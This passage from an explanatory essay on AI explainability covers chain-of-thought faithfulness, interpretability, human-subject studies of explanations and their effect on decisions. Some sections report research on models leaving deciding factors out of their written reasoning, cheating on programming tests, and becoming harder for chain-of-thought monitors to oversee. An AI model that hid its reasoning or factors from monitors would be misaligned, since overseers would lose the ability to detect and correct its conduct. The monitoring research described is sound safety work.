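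A loan officer who sees only the final reply would learn even less. In a rougher count by keywords, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces and 28.6% of final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt asked the models to select one answer, not to explain it, so they had no particular reason to mention the hint in a short reply. Young's conclusion that the models suppress the information therefore goes too far.

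### What a missing hint proves

Reasoning that leaves out the hint can still accurately describe part of what produced the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test wrongly counts such incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. In their experiments on three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then ran two other tests on those same chains.

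In the first test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for 60% in one. In the second test, they altered the model's weights to make it unlearn one step of the reasoning, then checked whether its direct answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through reasoning that never mentioned it. For example, the professor's opinion might steer the argument towards C.

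Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. They take this to suggest that the reasoning is often a compressed account, and that more sampling recovers what was left out. But even if each attempt has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will mention it 89% of the time. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in the question's metadata or when black squares marked an option.

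The criticism refutes the claim that reasoning that doesn't mention the hint must be unrelated to the answer. It helps an applicant less, because an applicant gets one explanation, not 16. If that explanation truthfully cites the applicant's debts but omits the postcode that tipped the decision, the discrimination is just as hard to find whether the explanation is called incomplete or unfaithful.

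### Tasks that need written reasoning

A better argument for relying on a chain of thought is that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the writing is part of the computation and carries evidence about it. Similarly, few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, so anyone who watches them do it on paper sees much of the calculation. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the failures in earlier hint tests came from questions the models could answer without reasoning. In their own experiments, where the reasoning was necessary, a monitor reading it did almost perfectly.

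Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, accept part of this argument. Their objection is that a model may need written reasoning to reach its answer without needing it to take account of a particular factor. Suppose a model has to diagnose a patient and must first convert the laboratory values into familiar units. It needs to write out the conversion, but it can allow for the patient's age in a single step that leaves no trace in the text. The researchers distinguish four levels:

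- **Level 0:** the model may be able to reach the answer without written reasoning.
- **Level 1:** it needs written reasoning to reach the answer, but the factor can enter separately.
- **Level 2:** the factor can act only through the reasoning, though perhaps just by tilting many steps slightly.
- **Level 3:** the model has to spend a number of consecutive steps mainly on the factor.

To test the lower levels, they compared how often a model gave a certain answer with and without the factor in the prompt. Suppose the model reaches the correct diagnosis in 50% of attempts when the prompt states the patient's sex, and in 40% when it doesn't. Then sex must have made a difference to at least (50 − 40)/50 = 20% of the correct answers. If the reasoning mentions sex as a reason for only 1% of those answers, the monitorability score is 1/20, or 0.05, where 1 is a pass. This calculation also allows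 for answers that the model would have given anyway, whereas Young's test attributes a switch to the suggested option to the hint even if the model switched by chance.

For Level 1, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without written reasoning. On a hard medical-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the written reasoning. They also found failures at Level 2.

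Sex can be medically relevant, so the result is evidence that the explanations omitted a factor, not that the diagnoses were prejudiced. The method also measures the effect across many answers, so it can't show a patient whether sex affected their own diagnosis.

Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become dependable at Level 3 if the factor takes enough consecutive steps, the reasoning is legible, nobody has trained the model to hide the factor, and the model has little control over what its reasoning reveals. Cheating on a difficult programming test may well take that many steps, and monitors have caught models doing this with high reliability. But a bias against a surname or a postcode can affect a decision in a single step. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of an elaborate plan than of prejudice in a loan decision, and many loan decisions are probably easy enough for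 a model to make without written reasoning.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from most of the leading AI companies described chain-of-thought monitoring as a new and fragile opportunity. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a system's behavior, such as whether it cheated. Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed a set of tests to track it in *Monitoring Monitorability*, because they thought further scaling or different training might reduce it.

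In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues study what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. They use two indirect measures. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. This improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, which means better text prediction after initial training. The second is controllability, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on instruction. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

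Each measure bears on the argument from necessity, because a model that solves more problems without writing needs written reasoning for fewer of them, and a model with more control over its reasoning can leave more out. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) found that none of the 13 models it tested followed instructions about its reasoning more than 15.4% of the time, so the danger of models leaving things out through such control seemed remote at the time. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, and continued to break it.

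Some recent models appear harder to monitor through their written reasoning. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute has also found in pre-release tests that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning. This would let outsiders judge how far to rely on a new model's written reasoning.

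Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. In ordinary models, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. The method is promising for predicting what a model is about to do but less useful for explaining why, because a made-up reason that always ends in "so refuse the loan" also predicts the refusal perfectly.

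### Tracing a computation inside the model

Researchers can check a model's account of a decision against its internal activity while it produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers traced parts of this activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many of the model's neurons responded to seemingly unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for the layers that contain them. The substitute has 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept.

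For a given prompt, the researchers recorded which features were active and how strongly each one promoted the others and the final answer. They added error terms wherever the substitute model differed from the original. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without trying to explain them. Removing minor connections left a graph of the steps from prompt to answer. The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, they suppressed or activated groups of features in the original and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

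In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin, along with a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento".

They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The answer was right and the explanation is a valid way to add, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that the model had used a different method. The model had learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but it had learned to add by being corrected on its answers. Even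 if such an explanation doesn't describe how the model added, it might help someone predict the model's answers to other sums.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in the successful cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. A graph can therefore show that a model's account is false, as it did for the addition, but it can't confirm that an account is true. If postcode is missing from the graph of a loan decision, it may still have influenced the decision through an error term or a connection that the researchers removed. A loan file is also far longer than a one-line sum. As the complexity proofs showed, finding the smallest circuit is hard even in simple networks.

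### What single neurons represent

Work in 2026 suggests that researchers may not need the substitute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a computation can be described about as sparsely with a model's own neurons as with learned features, and traced circuits through the neurons directly. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, and finds that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

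Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may have started with one function and gradually extended it. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata cautions against relying too heavily on the 90% figure, because it depends on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one thing.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the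 cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

A decision may also depend on fewer neurons than the size of a model suggests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, but this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. Distinguishing a passage about poor credit from one about a poor neighbourhood would be harder, and more useful to someone looking for discrimination.

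The results are less favourable for large models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep any rise in error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many for each token. Each neuron may be readable while the list of those that mattered to one decision is far too long for anyone to read.

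An investigator can test whether one particular factor influenced a model's decision. If a bank's language model refuses an applicant and cites high debts, for example, the investigator can look for neurons that respond to postcodes, switch them off and run the application again. A change from "no" to "yes" would be good evidence that the stated reason was incomplete. If the answer stays the same, postcode may still have affected the decision through neurons that the investigator missed. The test requires access to the model's weights, so the applicant can't run it, and neither can a bank that rents its model from a company that keeps the weights private.

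## Experiments on whether people understand explanations

Even when a bank gives an applicant a faithful explanation of a refusal, asking whether the applicant understands it is an unreliable test, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices work, an effect Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar drop in self-rated understanding among people who had read SHAP-style explanations and then had to answer questions about the model.

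Forward simulation replaces the rating with a test of whether people can predict the model's decisions in new cases. Someone who has understood the explanation "bad record and no collateral" should predict that the loan model will also refuse a richer applicant with the same two problems. The experimenter compares the prediction with the model's output, so the participant's confidence doesn't affect the result.

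People can sometimes predict a model's decisions without using the explanation, which weakens the test. Anyone who knows that banks dislike bad credit records will guess many loan decisions correctly. A good experiment therefore needs a task in which common sense doesn't help.

### A test that common sense cannot solve

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed such a task for 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw curves that rose and fell at random. The researchers had added a peak or a dip somewhere on each curve, taking up 15% of its length. An added peak put the curve in class A, and an added dip put it in class B. The random movement produced peaks and dips of similar size, so participants couldn't tell by eye which one the researchers had added.

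The explanation was a heatmap that highlighted part of the curve, in the style of a feature attribution. It showed where the deciding feature was but not whether to look for a peak or a dip. The researchers set the rule and the decisions themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew the correct explanation and could make it wrong by a chosen amount. They shifted the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one quality level, on 20 practice curves with feedback and 20 test curves without.

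| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average prediction accuracy | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Participants with 70% or 55% correct heatmaps did significantly worse than those with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with both no loss of accuracy and a loss of nearly 15 percentage points. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, as accuracy was already close to the .5 expected from guessing.

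The average of .690 combines people who had learned to predict the AI with people who hadn't. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, a score that someone guessing would reach about once in 170 attempts. Many of the others stayed near chance. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who did well, and at 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right.

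Only 14 of the 51 could name the rule, although it was as simple as "peaks or dips". Twelve of those 14 were among the 23 good predictors. Of the other 11 good predictors, nine described some other pattern and two reported none. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, or they may have found an abstract shape hard to put into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap and not the curve underneath, writing, for example, that the AI focused on the hot areas.

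Participants also rated their own understanding. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the group with 70% correct heatmaps and 37% of the group with 55% correct heatmaps, although both groups predicted barely better than chance. Across all participants, ratings of different aspects of the explanation correlated strongly with each other (.65 to .83) but much less with prediction accuracy (at most .24). The ratings were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then mainly among people who predicted well. Questionnaires are therefore least useful for identifying people who have misunderstood.

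Every participant received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a poor heatmap is merely useless or does harm by drawing attention to the wrong place. It also tested only one kind of explanation and one kind of error, and Baer and colleagues do not know where existing methods would fall on their scale. In some ways, though, the task was easy. The AI followed one simple rule and never made a mistake, and participants had 20 practice cases with feedback, whereas a refused applicant usually gets one explanation and no practice.

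### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

A language model's explanation of itself may be unfaithful and still help people predict what the model will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In the first phase, 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered version of the question. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

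With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Each phase had about 700 predictions, so the gain of two percentage points in accuracy may well be due to chance. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help both people and language models predict a model's behaviour. Their human results are better evidence that explanations make people feel more certain than that they improve people's predictions.

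The effect depended on how the researchers had altered the question. With the explanation, accuracy was six points higher when the new version added background facts, but two points lower when GPT-3.5 had written the new version. When the new version reversed an assumption in the original, volunteers were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

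The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible pupils free or cheaper school lunches, and a volunteer correctly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new answer, and some volunteers then changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

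Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models, which are cheaper than volunteers. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. But on the questions people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A large gain for a language model is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

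### When the test subject ignores the explanation

Such scores can be misleading even for language models. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how another model would classify texts, such as short biographies sorted by profession. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always chose the correct category would match it 50% of the time. Yet on several datasets, a predictor given only the task and the category names, without any explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions, matched it more than 70% of the time. The predictor must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

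Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly for three of the four language models that served as predictors. The quality of the explanations sometimes made no difference to the scores. In a test that used the occupations dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described the concept that mattered for "dentist" with words such as "scholarship" and "professor", while another used "teeth" and "dentistry". Both methods got the same average score, 0.712.

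Poché and colleagues found a flaw in the obvious remedy, which is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1" so that the predictor has to learn from the explanations. This change rewards explanations that reveal the hidden names. A fake explanation they wrote, which only named the predicted category, scored higher than every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They do not claim that language models never use explanations, and the gains were clearest where the classification task was hard. They recommend testing on more of the classifier's errors, because a predictor that only knows the right answers will fail to predict those errors.

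The same advice applies to experiments with people. If a lender tests its explanations on routine refusals, staff may predict every refusal from experience. Cases where the model decides differently from an experienced lender are a better test of whether staff understand it.

### Long explanations, new terms and too many numbers

Earlier experiments looked at what makes an explanation hard to use. One starting point was George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be a familiar group, so nine letters are easier to remember as three well-known abbreviations. This suggests that an explanation should be short, and that naming a recurring combination of conditions should make the explanation easier to follow.

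Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested how well people could use if-then rules for choosing meals or medicines for imaginary aliens. Participants had no prior knowledge of what an alien should eat, so they had to rely on the rules. They predicted the system's recommendation, checked a given recommendation against the rules, and decided whether a change to the alien's circumstances would make a difference. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts they defined and how often the same conditions recurred. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, and the pattern was similar across the three tasks and for both meals and medicines.

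In an earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), participants were 12 to 15 seconds faster when recurring combinations had no names and the rules spelled them out each time. They also found those rules easier to use. The researchers had expected names to save time, because the rules could then refer to a combination in a word or two. But a reader who meets a new name has to find its definition and keep it in mind, which may take longer than reading a few extra words. A lender that writes "adverse credit profile" and defines it elsewhere may therefore make its letter shorter but harder to use.

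More complicated rules mostly made participants slower and had much less effect on their accuracy. The extra time is less of a problem for an applicant reading a letter at home than for an official with a few minutes for each case.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. In the first two, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model differed.

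People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. They only had to remember that each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Showing the whole calculation helped people if it was short enough to do in their heads, but otherwise made their predictions worse. The researchers noticed this harmful effect only when they looked back over their results, but it appeared in both experiments.

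The formula also distracted people from the apartment itself. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model predicted a price $700,000 higher than it would have with one bathroom. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct this overestimate than people who couldn't. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those participants, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

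### Attention, memory and training

The remedy that helps people shows what was limiting them. A one-line message was enough to make people notice the odd apartment, so they could understand the problem but hadn't been paying attention to it.

People probably struggled with the eight-feature formula mostly because of limited working memory. Multiplying eight numbers by eight others and adding up the results is easy on paper or with a calculator but hard in one's head. The alien experiments also suggest this, since people generally reached the right answer if they took more time. Shorter explanations, fewer new terms and something to write on should all help with this kind of limit.

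In the experiment with the curves, the heatmap showed people where to look, and a fully correct heatmap left little else to search. People who still failed had not learned how to read what it highlighted. This looks like a limit of training, although Baer and colleagues say they can't tell from their data why some participants stayed near chance. Nobody has tested whether 200 practice curves would have worked better than 20.

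### What world champions learned from AlphaZero

Some people also suspect that the most capable systems contain knowledge no person could learn, however well it was taught. Chess is a good place to test this because the best programs have played better than any human for decades. One of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games.

Some evidence suggests that such programs do not represent chess in human terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined another neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in its deeper ones. People may still be able to learn a concept that is unfamiliar to them, and researchers can test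 this by trying to teach it.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did so in several steps:

1. They took a position and compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one it had considered.
2. They recorded the activity inside the network after each move in both sequences. Call these lists of numbers z⁺ₜ for the preferred sequence and z⁻ₜ for the worse one, where t counts the moves.
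3. They looked for a third list of numbers, v, that represents a concept favouring the preferred sequence. It had to satisfy v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t, with the sum of its absolute values as small as possible, which makes most of its entries zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.
4. They kept a concept only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
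5. They removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's own games did not account for them better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They first attempted a set without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no verbal explanation and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the experiment also tested forward simulation.

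| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from a quarter to nearly half. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn advance weakened the black king's position, so a few moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions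 and two of four afterwards.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The players were also among the best in the world, so the result does not show that an ordinary club player could learn the same things. The researchers chose concepts that another program could learn from examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge that is hard to teach. Not everything they removed was beyond people, since many candidates were already familiar or applied to only one position.

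The study of grandmasters shows that people can learn from a system without an explanation in words. The researchers describe the concepts only tentatively and admit that their descriptions may be incomplete. The grandmasters improved by studying examples, which required a great deal of prior training and considerable time for each position.

### A result that people could check before they understood it

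In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, two different inputs that are close enough together never give the same output. The conjecture was that such a map can always be reversed, which would mean that inputs far apart never give the same output either. The counterexample turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

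(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm that (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). A further short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Together, these two facts disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents a computer-checked proof dated 20 July, the day Alpöge announced the result.

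None of this explains why the example works. For a map of this size, the determinant would normally contain more than a thousand terms that vary with x, y and z, but here they all cancel out. Terence Tao tried to understand why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, posted on his blog What's new on 21 July 2026. He reworked a geometric explanation that other mathematicians had already found so that it depended on as few apparent coincidences as possible.

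The map multiplies a linear expression by a quadratic one to give a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three different pairs, because any of its three factors can be the linear one, so nobody can reverse the map from the output alone. But if we know that the linear factor is close to t − 2, we can still identify it after a slight change to the cubic, because the roots move only slightly. The map can therefore be reversed locally but not globally, as the counterexample requires.

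To finish the construction, Tao had to show that a certain curved set of these pairs can be reshaped into ordinary three-dimensional space. A calculation confirms this, but he writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that account for which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formula, but they described the numbers in front of those combinations as still unexplained. Tao's construction produces those numbers, apart from trivial changes of variable, but it relies on the step he cannot fully explain.

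Checking the result was therefore separate from understanding it, which required expert mathematicians. They came to understand the counterexample, but their explanation doesn't address how Claude found it, and nobody had to know that before accepting the result.

Neither chess nor this piece of mathematics has yet produced clear evidence of machine knowledge that people cannot learn. Such evidence would be hard to obtain, because a failure to learn may only mean that the teaching was poor or too short. For someone refused a loan, the more immediate obstacle is the time and training that learning takes. A mathematician can accept the counterexample without understanding it, because anyone can check the three inputs, but a loan applicant has no simple calculation that would show whether the refusal was right.

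## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

Decision-makers, as well as refused applicants, may read explanations. Often an AI system gives advice and a loan officer or doctor makes the final decision. The explanation is then meant to help them rely on the advice appropriately. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this the explanation's utility, and treats it as separate from its faithfulness and from how sensible it looks.

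### Three groups and two comparisons

In the standard experiment, one group of people makes a series of decisions alone, a second group also sees the AI's advice, and a third sees the advice and an explanation. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often each group is right. To isolate the effect of the explanation, they must compare the third group with the second, because comparing it with the first measures the effect of the advice and the explanation together.

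*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) used this design with real-world data and choices between two answers. The AI's predictions tended to help people, but explaining those predictions brought no specific further improvement.

Explanations can change people's behaviour without improving their decisions. Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with the help of an AI that is right on 80 of them and wrong on 20.

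| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 | 64 + 12 = 76 |
| Advice and explanation | 70 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 84 | 70 + 6 = 76 |
| Officer copies the AI | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 + 0 = 80 |

The explanation makes the officer follow the AI 12 more times. The AI is right in six of those cases and wrong in the other six, so the officer's accuracy stays at 76%.

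The last row shows that an improvement can be misleading too. An officer who stops thinking and copies the AI makes more correct decisions than one who uses some judgement. When the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person defer to it can raise accuracy, even a meaningless explanation. Some researchers therefore choose tasks that people and the AI do about equally well. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports that in those studies, people did no better with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone.

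### The average effect

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined results from nine articles. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27. Both covered only tasks in which people choose between categories. The figures below are differences between group averages, given in standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

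| Advice with explanation, compared with | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

A difference of 0.59 means the average person with advice and an explanation does better than about 72% of people who decide alone. A difference of 0.09 means the average person with both does better than about 54% of people with only the advice. The second comparison had 999 participants in the earlier analysis and 7,706 in the later one. The extra data made the effect statistically significant but hardly changed its size.

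Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. The benefit was 0.05 and not significant in the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations based on similar examples.

The effects measured so far look more like many small ones than a mix of large benefits in some settings and large losses in others that average out close to zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. But when Haag removed five unusual results, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average stayed at about 0.10.

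People don't seem to learn much from the explanations either. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), participants did three tasks and had an AI's help only in the second. They did better with its help, whether or not it included explanations, but they did no better in the third task than in the first. Chess grandmasters did improve after studying AlphaZero's solutions, but they were experts and were trying to learn.

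### Explanations that argue for the advice

Language models can write a paragraph of argument for their advice, which most people find easier to read than a list of SHAP values. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such arguments help. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 67–76% of the time on these tasks. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

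The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The increase was just short of significant with persuasive explanations and smaller still with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing. The researchers had expected people to rely on the AI more as the explanations became more persuasive.

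When they analyzed right and wrong predictions separately, they found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, as in the loan example. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. The lack of a significant change in accuracy also doesn't prove that accuracy stayed the same. If people follow both right and wrong advice five percentage points more often, and the AI is right 70% of the time, their accuracy rises by two points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

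The persuasive explanations had no visible advantage to offset this. About 23% of the people who saw them were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation or none, but this difference was not significant. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

### Why two medical reviews disagree

Two reviews give very different impressions of how much explanations help clinicians. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 34 studies that measured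 effects on decisions, and classed 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative.

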